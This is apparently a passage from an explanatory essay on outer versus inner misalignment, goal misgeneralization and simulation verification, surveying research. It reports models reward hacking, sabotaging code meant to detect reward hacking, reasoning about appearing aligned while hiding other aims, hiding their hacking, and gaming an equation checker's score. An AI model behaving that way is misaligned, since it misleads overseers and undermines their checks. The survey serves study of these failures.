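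This definition treats the objective as if it applied everywhere, like an equation. That separates a wrong objective from other failures, but it groups failed optimisation and misgeneralization together. Hubinger divides these other failures differently, by whether the model appears to pursue the right objective and whether it pursues that objective well, and reserves "inner alignment" for models that search with an objective of their own. Readers asked which distribution the infinite data should come from. Hubinger conceded that a reward may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down where it isn't. This might matter for an objective like "be helpful", though it hardly matters for "touch the coin".

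Maier and colleagues also group misgeneralization with other errors, because they use "inner misalignment" for all of a model's excess loss. They measure that loss over the situations a system meets after deployment, so misgeneralization adds to it. The scattered mistakes of an image classifier whose training stopped too early also add to it, though they don't suggest that the classifier has any goal.

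Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. Read literally, that would make CoinRun misspecified, because the coin was always on the right during training. Shah and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the earlier article, avoid this by limiting misspecification to incorrect feedback. Every reward the CoinRun agent received was correct, but the rewards weren't varied enough to single out one goal. Shah and colleagues call this underspecification and equate it with the inner problem.

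The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers, uses looser definitions. Goal misspecification means the goal a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, which covers a badly worded request to a finished chatbot as well as a training objective. Goal misgeneralisation means a model draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data", with CoinRun as the example. Taken alone, that phrase would also cover the cyclone networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can occur together, since a model may learn from an imperfect objective and also generalise badly from it.

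### Goals left over from earlier training

The 2022 experiments showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not which wrong goal it will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from the agent's training history. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave another 96 agents.

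Each test maze contained two objects, drawn from 24 combinations of colour and shape, some of them new to the agents. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object it reached first. In training, the agents had only one object to go for, so the reward did not train them to choose consistently between two. Their choices were still fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers used three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score. Excluding near ties, the scores predicted which object the agent reached first more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

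Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had a weaker preference for diamonds. In a similar earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. It seems that the preference depends on the particular colours and shapes, and that no general rule about colour and shape would have predicted both results.

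Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on red crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small mathematical model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal changes the values of its features until they add up to a fixed level. In the simplest version, all features learn equally fast, and the goal's colour and shape each account for half of the change. The table applies this version with a fixed level of 1 and all values starting at 0.

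| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, red starts the second stage at 0.5, so the red cross is only 0.5 short of its target, and red and cross gain 0.25 each. The second stage doesn't change the diamond's value. The first two agents value the red cross equally, so they would do equally well on their final objective. But the second agent prefers a red ring to a black cross, while the first has no preference between them. The order of the stages matters here only because the two goals share a feature, and Brown and Young also found strong order effects only when goals shared a feature.

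Brown and Young's full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze. They measured the gap between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

| Prediction based on | Gap |
|---|---|
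| All training stages, in order | 0.151 |
| All training stages, ignoring order | 0.153 |
| The last stage only | 0.204 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |

An agent's history helped predict its choices, although the order of its training stages added little on average. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model still predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than assigning equal probability to every choice did.

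This is a serious problem for any check based on the final objective. Two agents can finish training on the same objective and do equally well on it, yet pursue different goals in a new maze because of what they learned earlier. Brown and Young chose to study sequences because developers also train large language models in several stages. However, their evidence comes from one type of network with 4.8 million weights, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and they trained each agent only once.

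Their study examines how goals generalise, and mostly leaves open whether they generalise wrongly. An agent trained on a single object meets that object in only 23 of the 276 test pairs. In the other 253, neither object earned it a reward in training. If an agent trained on red crosses must choose between a blue cross and a red diamond, its reward doesn't determine which choice would be a mistake, and the designers may never have decided either.

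## Can a wrong objective and a wrong generalization be told apart?

When a trained model misbehaves, its developers need to know whether to rewrite the objective or change something else about the training. Engineers face a similar choice when a simulation disagrees with an experiment, because either the equations or the calculation may be wrong. Philosophers of science disagree about how cleanly these two kinds of error can be separated, and alignment researchers have had much the same argument about outer and inner failures.

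### Two errors that cancel

Frigg and Reiss (2009), in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, separate the questions that engineers call verification and validation. They regard verification as purely mathematical once someone has decided how close to the true solution is close enough. Scientists already faced the question of validation with models they could solve on paper.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg replies that modellers often can't answer the two questions separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equations in a simulation often reflect a compromise between what best describes the system and what a computer can handle. Modellers sometimes even choose equations that cancel errors in the calculation. (One sentence in that entry swaps the usual terms, calling verification the empirical part and validation the mathematical part.)

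The decay curve shows how this could happen. With steps of 0.1, Euler's method gives 0.3487 at t = 1, where the true value is 0.3679. A modeller who couldn't use smaller steps might change the equation from y′ = −y to y′ = −0.9516y. Each step then multiplies y by 1 − 0.09516 = 0.9048, which is e^(−0.1), so the program is right at every step. But the new equation has the wrong decay rate, and the program also solves it inaccurately, giving 0.3679 at t = 1 when the equation's true solution is 0.3861. Halving the step would make the answer worse, changing it to 0.3772.

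Frigg and Reiss concede that modellers in practice often test the equations and the calculation only together. They recognise this as a version of the Duhem problem, which is that a failed test of several assumptions together doesn't show which one is wrong, and they think it has no general solution. They still want to keep the two questions separate, because faulty equations and faulty calculations need different repairs, and because errors that cancel in one case may not cancel in the next. For example, if the modeller doubles the altered coefficient to simulate a substance that decays twice as fast, the program gives 0.121 at t = 1, where the true value is 0.135.

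Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, points out that this dispute conflates the claim that modellers *can* always verify and validate separately with the claim that they *must* do so to be justified in trusting the result. Refuting the first claim wouldn't refute the second, because if modellers had to do the two separately and sometimes couldn't, some simulations would be untrustworthy.

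Kadowaki rejects both claims. The objection to the first is that the method of manufactured solutions works best with smooth invented solutions, while simulations of galaxies include processes with sharp cut-offs, such as star formation. The tests therefore cover an unrepresentative part of what the program will have to calculate. Kadowaki also uses galaxy simulations to argue, against the second claim, that physical and numerical evidence can legitimately support each other.

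Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, is more hopeful about separating them. The paper recommends that modellers not change a verified component when the whole simulation later disagrees with an experiment, and that they simulate the same system with two or more different models. The first rule would have ruled out the change from 1 to 0.9516.

### Did Arakawa change the equations?

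The standard example of an equation altered to suit a computer comes from meteorology. In 1955 Norman Phillips ran the first simulation of the circulation of the entire atmosphere. Küppers and Lenhard (2005) recount in *Validation of Simulation* that six basic equations were enough to reproduce the main wind patterns, but that after about four simulated weeks the energy grew explosively and the patterns dissolved into chaos.

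*Arakawa's Computation Device*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, explains that the cause was the grid, not the rounding errors Phillips first suspected. A grid can't represent waves shorter than about two of its intervals, so they appear in the calculation as longer waves. For example, a wave one and a third intervals long can have the values 1, 0, −1 and 0 at successive grid points, the same values as a wave four intervals long. The calculation then amplified these false waves at every step.

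The problem was in the term that describes how moving air carries its spin, or vorticity, from place to place. In an idealised two-dimensional flow without friction, this term leaves the average kinetic energy and the average squared vorticity unchanged. The usual grid formula conserves neither. Arakawa (1966), in *Computational Design for Long-Term Numerical Integration of the Equations of Fluid Motion*, compared several grid formulas and proved that the average of three of them conserves both. This average, the Arakawa operator, stopped the explosive growth.

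Küppers and Lenhard conclude that Arakawa had stopped trying to solve the equations and was imitating the atmosphere instead. Friction in the real atmosphere turns kinetic energy into heat, so they regard a rule that conserves kinetic energy as contrary to the physics. They also think the simulation no longer had to approach a solution of the basic equations, "not even in the limit". By their account, the model's performance won people over. In a 1978 comparison of three atmospheric models, only Arakawa's behaved as irregularly as the real atmosphere does outside the tropics.

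The 1966 paper doesn't support the claim about the limit. Arakawa shows that the new operator has the same order of accuracy as the formulas it combines, so the operator approaches the original term, with an error that shrinks with the square of the grid spacing. The conservation rules also come from the frictionless equation. A modeller who wants friction can add it as a separate term.

A simpler problem shows the difference between changing an equation and choosing a better way to solve it. The equations x′ = −y and y′ = x move a point around a circle, so x² + y² stays constant. Euler's method with step size h multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h² at every step. With h = 0.1, that makes it about 21,000 times too large after 1,000 steps. A different method solves the same equations but computes x′ and y′ at each step from the average of the old and new values of x and y, which keeps x² + y² exactly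 constant.

Arakawa's reply to his colleagues does give Küppers and Lenhard's reading some support. AIP reports that when they objected that nature doesn't conserve squared vorticity, he said the rule was only a device to make the calculation behave more realistically. Convergence also gives little assurance on a very coarse grid. A NASA climate model that borrowed the scheme used cells up to 1,000 km across, and modellers had to rely largely on comparison with the real climate to trust its results. So the case supports Winsberg's point about how modellers come to trust a simulation, but it is a poor example of an equation altered to cancel an error.

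### Reward as a chisel

In alignment, the best-known criticism of the division is Alex Turner's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2022). It criticizes the strategy of writing an objective that captures what people want, then training a model to care only about that objective. Turner argues that both steps are harder than the original problem and that neither is necessary.

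Suppose the designers want a machine that makes diamonds, and they build an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. A machine whose only goal is a high estimate will look for plans that the evaluator overrates. The evaluator would therefore have to stay accurate while something far more intelligent than the designers searches for its errors. Turner would rather have a machine whose goal is to make diamonds, because it would have no reason to look for such plans.

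Inner alignment requires a mind to adopt its training objective as its own goal, which Turner says nobody has ever observed. The human brain has circuits that respond to rewards such as sugar, but people don't devote their lives to activating them. A soldier who dives on a grenade to save friends isn't maximising reward. On Turner's account, past rewards shaped the soldier's values without becoming what the soldier values. If human values form this way, they are examples of inner alignment failure.

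Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't want lifted paws for their own sake, so the reward is wrong as a statement of the goal, but it still helps teach the dog to stand.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found something similar in medical image classifiers. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, so developers often train with a loss that counts missed cases more heavily, for example 99 times as much. Autor and colleagues compared this with training on the ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards. If the ordinary model gives a probability q, the adjusted prediction is

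99q / (99q + 1 − q),

which turns 1 per cent into 50 per cent. They scored both models on the weighted loss. The model trained on the ordinary loss won at every stage of training and in every run.

They explain this by how much the network can reduce each loss by learning. Take a group of patients, half of them ill, whom the network can't yet tell apart. Under the ordinary loss, its best prediction is a 50 per cent chance of illness for everyone. This gives a loss of 0.693 per patient, all of which could be removed by learning to tell them apart. Under the weighted loss, its best prediction is 99 per cent for everyone. If we rescale the weights to average 1, this gives a loss of only 0.056 per patient, so learning to tell them apart can reduce it very little. The weighted loss describes what the doctors want more accurately, but the network learns less about pneumonia from it.

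The essay itself contains two replies to Turner. It quotes Paul Christiano, who doesn't think one can look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another part inner. Christiano mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan, in which developers first find a good objective and then build a system that adopts it. Rohin Shah compares the idea that training produces models with high reward to Newtonian mechanics, and the chisel view to quantum mechanics. In this analogy, the chisel view describes learning more accurately but is harder to reason with, so the first idea is a useful shortcut for anyone who remembers where it fails.

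Turner's argument is strong against the demand for a perfect objective that a model then pursues single-mindedly, but weaker against the modest claim that some failures come from rewarding the wrong thing. The boat went in circles because circling earned points, whether or not it "cared" about them. Turner also says the main unsolved problem is how to predict and control the way a model generalises, which is close to what other researchers mean by the inner problem.

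### Scoring the bad behaviour

Developers can tell a wrong objective from a wrong generalization by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward, as Langosco and colleagues did to distinguish the upturned brick from the CoinRun agent. If the score is high, the objective was wrong. If the score is low, the model misgeneralized, provided that it scored well in training. If the model also scored poorly in training, the optimisation may have failed.

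The test works only if the objective gives a score in the new situation, and many objectives don't. In most of Brown and Young's test mazes, neither object had earned the agent a reward in training. If human raters supplied the rewards, developers can ask how the raters would have scored the new behaviour. But those hypothetical scores had no influence on the model, so they are an odd basis for deciding what went wrong in training.

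Researchers can also classify the same failure differently when they are told more about it. *Pop quiz* describes two failures, the second of which is the first with more information added. Its author presented both to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority called the first outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner misalignment. The post concludes that sorting failures into these two categories is misguided.

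*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes sorting failures by cause instead. A failure is outer if incorrect rewards during training mainly caused it, and inner if the model's own tendencies in generalising did. This avoids hypothetical rewards, but someone has to weigh the causes. For example, if raters wrongly approved three answers in a thousand and the model later behaves like those three everywhere, both causes contributed. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests deciding in advance which mistakes the reward function should prevent and which the training process should prevent. This would settle which label applies, but only by convention.

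A learned reward model causes a different problem. Chatbot developers often can't write a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare answers, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose that in every comparison the more accurate answer was also the longer one. The reward model might then learn to score an answer as 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × length, just as the two features that always agreed ended up with equal weights. A short answer with accuracy 1 and length 0 scores 0.5, while a long one with accuracy 0 and length 2 scores 1, so the chatbot learns to ramble. By the scoring test, the chatbot's objective was wrong, because rambling scores high. But the reward model's own objective was to match people's preferences, and it fails to do so on this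 pair, where people prefer the accurate answer. The same failure is therefore outer misspecification for the chatbot and misgeneralization for the reward model.

The label is still useful if developers apply it to one network at a time. Here they can use it to identify the reward model as the network to fix, by training it on comparisons in which the more accurate answer is the shorter one. Training the chatbot on more questions with the same reward model would not help.

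### The same code with a different request

Experiments on language models have produced failures that are harder to classify as a wrong objective or a wrong generalization. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

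In a control experiment, the assistant's code was the same, but the users said they needed insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. A model trained on those examples showed almost no general misbehaviour, so the flawed code alone can't explain the first model's hostility. A natural explanation is that the first model learned something like "act maliciously", which fits giving users flawed code without telling them, while the second only had to learn to do what the user asked.

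The scoring test cannot classify the hostile answers, because fine-tuning rewarded the model for reproducing particular pieces of code and included no reference answer for a question about ruling the world. The objective was arguably wrong, since nobody should want a model to supply flawed code secretly, but that fault explains only the flawed code. The spread to other subjects depends on how the model generalised.

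Researchers have since used this sensitivity to the request in a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in all capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

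A two-weight model shows one way this could work. Let the tendency to answer in Spanish be b + wp, where p is 1 if the prompt includes an instruction to do so and 0 if it doesn't. A model that already follows instructions starts with b = 0 and w = 1. If every training example includes the instruction, the output is already 1, so the loss is zero and b never changes. If no example includes it, p is always 0, so training has to raise b to 1, and the model answers in Spanish from then on. No instruction mentions capitals, so the model has to learn to use them as a general habit.

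### Cheating in production training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in Anthropic's training environments for programming. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where such tricks worked.

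The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways the tasks had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. In about half of its responses to simple questions, such as ones about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

The scoring test separates two failures in this episode. Cheating on the tests earned full marks, so the objective was wrong. The sabotage earned nothing in training, so it looks like misgeneralization. But the sabotage grew out of the cheating, and MacDiarmid and colleagues could prevent it either by stopping the model from cheating or by inoculation prompting, which means adding a line to the training instructions that says cheating is acceptable. With that line, the model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of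 cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

The tests and the way they were scored did not change in that comparison, so if the objective is only the scoring rule, it did not determine how the model behaved elsewhere. If the objective also includes the training inputs, the added line did change it, but only in a part that developers rarely think of as stating a goal.

After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations. This result was misleading, because the model still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. More varied safety training reduced the problem.

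In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues removed the wrong rewards altogether. They instructed a model to cheat on programming problems, discarded every answer that cheated, deleted the instruction to cheat, and trained the model on the remaining honest answers. Afterwards the model cheated more often than before, even on problems like those in training. Its final answers in training had all been honest, but the written reasoning that led to them still discussed cheating more than usual, and the model had learned from that reasoning too.

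Whether this case is a wrong objective or a wrong generalization depends on which objective we use to judge the cheating. The filter would reject a cheating answer, so by that standard the model misgeneralized. "Perfect labels" describes the filter accurately, but not the loss that changed the weights. That loss rewarded the model for reproducing whole responses, including the reasoning about cheating, so by that standard part of what training taught the model was wrong.

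This experiment nearly reverses inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for bad behaviour, the model shows it, and less of it carries over to ordinary use. Here, the model produced its answers when asked to cheat, but the request was removed from the training prompt. Training then associates the remaining reasoning about cheating with ordinary prompts.

### Choosing a repair

Frigg and Reiss defended their two questions by arguing that different faults need different repairs. The same argument supports distinguishing outer from inner failures in simple cases such as the circling boat and the CoinRun agent, where the scoring test correctly rules out a repair that would waste time.

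For the language models, a single label is more likely to mislead. Developers who called MacDiarmid and colleagues' result an outer failure would fix the tests, which is sensible but may not be possible for every loophole. If they called it an inner failure, they might change the instructions and leave a model that still cheats almost every time. For each failure, it is more useful to ask both where training rewarded something unwanted and what else the model could have learned from those examples.

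A repair aimed at the right problem can still have unintended effects. For example, a penalty for reward hacking that Google misapplied led a model to mention its hacking less.

The best of these experiments keep one part fixed while changing the other, a rule much like Pronskikh's. Betley and colleagues kept the code and changed the request, and MacDiarmid and colleagues kept the tests and changed the instructions. Each comparison required training another model, because the scores of a single run would not have shown either difference.

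## What would make a check of training informative about new situations?

A training score alone provides little evidence about how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, so any conclusion about that behavior needs an added assumption. Researchers have proposed several, each with drawbacks and limits.

### Searching for levels where the agent fails

The most direct approach is to widen the training distribution to include the situations that matter. A few levels with a moved coin helped the CoinRun agents, but rare levels have little effect on the average score. If 2 per cent of levels have a moved coin and an agent misses the coin's 10 points on 70 per cent of those, it loses an average of only 0.14 points per level, so training may stop before it corrects the fault.

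*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a worst case. An agent's regret on a level is the best average score any agent could get there, minus its own average score. Minimax regret training looks for the agent whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Against an agent that only goes right, the adversary would choose only levels with moved coins, and the agent would lose 7 points per level instead of 0.14.

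An adversary that selected levels for low scores rather than high regret might choose levels where the coin is out of reach, from which no agent can learn anything. Regret on such a level is zero because no agent could score higher.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved one theorem about ordinary training and another about minimax regret training. Both assume that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training stops within ε of its optimum. If the share of levels that would reveal a wrong goal is at most ε, ordinary training can return an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Minimax regret training returns an agent whose score is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. This second result is simple to explain when the agent can see the whole level. The agent could then in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible value of the largest regret is zero. An agent within ε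 of that value has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mix of them.

They tested the idea in three maze games. In the first, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. They varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. Ordinary training produced mice with the wrong goal in the first and third games until the share reached about 10 per cent, while in the second game 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. In the first game, every version of minimax regret training succeeded at 1 per cent, and some did at lower shares.

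The most successful version used an adversary that could edit levels and was given the best possible score on each, calculated by a separate algorithm. It worked in all three games at every share above zero. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the adversary has to estimate it from the agent's best score so far on that level. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Revealing levels had few chests, so the mouse rarely got a high score on them by chance, and the adversary underestimated how much better the mouse could have done.

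Developers who use this method don't have to guess that the coin's position matters, but they do have to supply a set of levels in which that position can vary and a reward that is still correct in the strangest of them. When the training set included no revealing levels, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create them. These conditions are realistic for a maze but much harder to meet for a chatbot, because no algorithm can calculate the best possible answer and the raters may be least reliable on the oddest questions.

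### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Such a model gives the effects of interfering with each part of the environment, as well as the patterns that appear when nobody interferes.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent must guess whether a lamp is lit, and turning on a switch lights the lamp 80 per cent of the time. An experimenter tells the agent, "I will turn on the switch with probability m and otherwise unscrew the bulb." The lamp is then lit with probability 0.8m, so the best guess changes from "unlit" to "lit" when m passes 0.625. Someone who sees the agent change its guess at 0.625 can calculate the strength of the switch's effect, 0.5/0.625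 = 0.8, without looking inside the agent. With enough such mixtures, the same procedure recovers all the causal relations that affect the agent's score, except in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate.

If the switch and the lamp are always on or off together in the training data, an agent can't learn from that data alone which one controls the other. It therefore can't be relied on to predict what happens when somebody interferes with one of them. To learn the direction of the effect, it needs examples of interference or a further assumption about how the data arose.

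The theorem is of limited use as a check because its premise is very strong. The agent has to do well under every change of a certain kind to every relevant part of its environment, and finite testing can't establish that directly. The proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, such as prediction. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other tasks, but *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without learning how its actions change its environment.

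The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that an agent with an excellent model of the world could still pursue the wrong goal. They prove this for any pair of goals that call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere. If a training method may return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, it may return one with the wrong goal.

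They apply this to honesty. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer supplies the labels. Every label is right, because the training set contains only code that the engineer can judge. A model that says whether the code is correct then earns the same reward as one that says what the engineer would conclude. The two models give different answers on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern a model can learn, because the model that predicts the engineer then scores best.

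The first of these results shows only that the wrong agent is possible, not that it is likely. It applies to training methods that have no bias towards any of the agents that do equally well in training. Real methods have implicit biases, which might favour the honest model or the other one. Still, nobody can rule out the wrong agent from training scores alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) similarly concludes that, even if a model of the world guides an agent, we can only put bounds on what it will do in a new environment from its past behaviour.

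### Testing on requirements the model hasn't seen

A held-out test set contains new examples but scores them by the training loss. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose holding out whole requirements as well. They call their framework Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how performance on a sample extends to new examples from the same distribution.

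Each requirement, called a proxy, has three parts: a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ. A model meets the requirement if its average loss over D is no higher than τ. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, while another might measure how often it collides in hazardous situations. The aim is to find the model least likely to violate a proxy drawn at random from a population of proxies.

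The thresholds stop good performance on one requirement from making up for failure on another. Hazards are rare, so under a single average loss, a car that predicts routine steering slightly better could score higher than a safer car. With separate proxies, once a car has met the steering requirement, better steering does not improve its result.

To measure how well a finished model meets requirements it hasn't seen, they score each one by the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't. The gap they want to estimate is the average of this score over the whole population minus its average over the training requirements. Their first theorem assumes that all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. To estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

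N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh proxies, with k = 1/ε examples from each,

rounding both up. The tester must also make N random draws from the training proxies, with k new examples each time. For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10, so the test takes 70,120 examples in all.

With an error of 0.1, this test might not detect a model that met every training requirement exactly but missed every new one by 0.3. The scores are squares, so the gap would be only 0.09. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 350,563 fresh proxies and about 70 million examples. For a tenfold reduction in error, a more elaborate estimator in the same paper needs about a hundred times as many examples, rather than a thousand times.

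A simpler test takes much less work. The tester draws 60 requirements, tries 35 examples of each, and accepts the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on all 60. If the model misses more than 10 per cent of the population's requirements by more than 0.1, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. However, the test can reject a good model, because one that only just meets a requirement may fail by chance.

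These figures hold only if the tester draws requirements independently from the population that matters. Suppose each requirement for CoinRun concerns one way of arranging the levels. If 2 per cent of the requirements involve a moved coin, a draw of 60 will contain none of those about 30 per cent of the time. If the people who wrote the requirements never thought of moving the coin, even a very large draw will contain no such requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this: "All of our guarantees are relative to the chosen proxy distribution." They suggest that an AI system could help write the requirements, but note that it might have the same blind spots as the model under test.

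So the framework still depends on a distribution of requirements, rather than examples. This is some improvement, because people can notice what is missing from a list of requirements more easily than from millions of training examples. As with an ordinary test set, developers who use the results to improve the model need new requirements to test it again. It is still an open question how many requirements a model must be trained on before it satisfies unseen ones.

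### Training that continues during use

Developers could instead accept that a model will make mistakes in new situations and correct them as they occur. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano argues that a good objective is enough if no single decision or small group of decisions matters very much. The developers keep scoring the model's behaviour in use and training it on the results. The model does badly on unfamiliar inputs for a while, but its mistakes get low scores and further training corrects them.

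In CoinRun, an agent loses at most 10 points by missing a coin. If the coins move after release and retraining takes 500 levels, the total loss is at most 5,000 points. That averages at most 0.005 points per level over a million levels, however badly the agent generalised at first.

A textbook result makes a version of this argument exact. Suppose a program has to answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and one of a million candidate rules always gives the right answer. For each question, the program gives the answer that most of the remaining rules give, is then told the right answer, and discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the remaining rules, so the program can make at most 19 mistakes. This limit holds for any questions in any order, so it needs no assumption about a training distribution. Neural networks don't learn by elimination, and nobody has a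 comparable limit for a large one, but the example shows that continued feedback can limit mistakes without such an assumption.

It also shows that the argument ignores how serious each mistake is, since any of the 19 could be a disaster. Retraining a weather model after it misses its first Category 5 cyclone doesn't help the people who relied on the forecast. Feedback must also arrive before the harm builds up. If thousands of copies of a model make the same mistake on the same day, the total harm may be as serious as that from a mistake in one very important decision. The method would fail completely for a model that behaved well until it had a chance to do something irreversible.

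Where the assumption holds, developers no longer need to know how the model will generalise. They still need the right objective, because continued training on a wrong one would reinforce the mistakes.

### Turning the data back into an equation

If a program could find the governing equation in the data, engineers could go back to ordinary verification. Unlike a network whose loss contains a known equation, such a program has to discover the equation. One common method, which Rowan also tried, searches a library of candidate terms for a small combination that fits the data.

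AI systems now run such searches by proposing equations and submitting them to an automatic checker. Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, found that a system could get the checker to accept false results without altering the data or the checker's rules.

To avoid calculating slopes from noisy data, the checker multiplies each term by smooth weighting functions, integrates the results, and tests whether the integrals balance. It computes the integrals from values at a series of times, and using too few times can make an integral badly wrong. For example, the integral of cos(12πt) from t = 0 to t = 1 is zero, but the function equals 1 at each of seven evenly spaced times from 0 to 1, so a calculation from those values gives 1. With 25 evenly spaced times, the calculation gives zero.

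Oikonomou and Raonic let the system choose only which of 12 numerical summaries the checker would see. Each summary used 7, 13 or 25 time points and two to five weighting functions. The checker could identify an equation, reject the library as lacking a necessary term, or leave the question open. A public score gave 10 points for a definite verdict, plus a bonus of up to 1 point for identifying an equation or up to 4 for rejecting the library.

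In one case, the library contained the true equation. The checker found it using 25 time points and two weighting functions, and the system scored 10.87. With seven time points and five weighting functions, the integrals were so inaccurate that the checker wrongly reported a missing term, and the system scored 13.77. The table shows the results for all cases. The second set comes from PDEBench, a public collection of simulated physical systems.

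| Cases | Choice of summary | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 simple equations | Highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 |
| | Four summaries must agree | 1,435 | 3 | 362 |
| | Always 25 times, five functions | 1,442 | 41 | 317 |
| 900 from PDEBench | Highest score | 828 | 72 | 0 |
| | Four summaries must agree | 645 | 0 | 255 |
| | Always 25 times, five functions | 900 | 0 | 0 |

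In the first set, maximising the score led the checker to reject the library in all 1,500 cases where it contained the true equation. The checker was right only in the 300 cases where a term was missing. On PDEBench, it mostly made the opposite error, accepting 69 equations that lacked a diffusion term.

The score was unusually bad because it gave more credit for rejecting a library than for finding an equation. But language models given the same choice were also sensitive to their instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a summary that led to a wrong verdict in 2 of 180 cases when Oikonomou and Raonic asked it to be accurate, and in 174 when they asked it to maximise the score.

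The underlying problem is that the checker itself lacked what engineers call solution verification. Using more time points reduced the typical mismatch between the data and the best-fitting equation from 0.945 with seven points to 0.028 with 13 and 0.017 with 25. A mismatch that shrinks this much on a finer grid comes mostly from the grid, not from a term missing from the equation. Requiring several summaries to agree also helped, but it didn't guarantee a correct verdict. On PDEBench, it left undecided 255 cases for which the finest of the 12 summaries gave the correct verdict.

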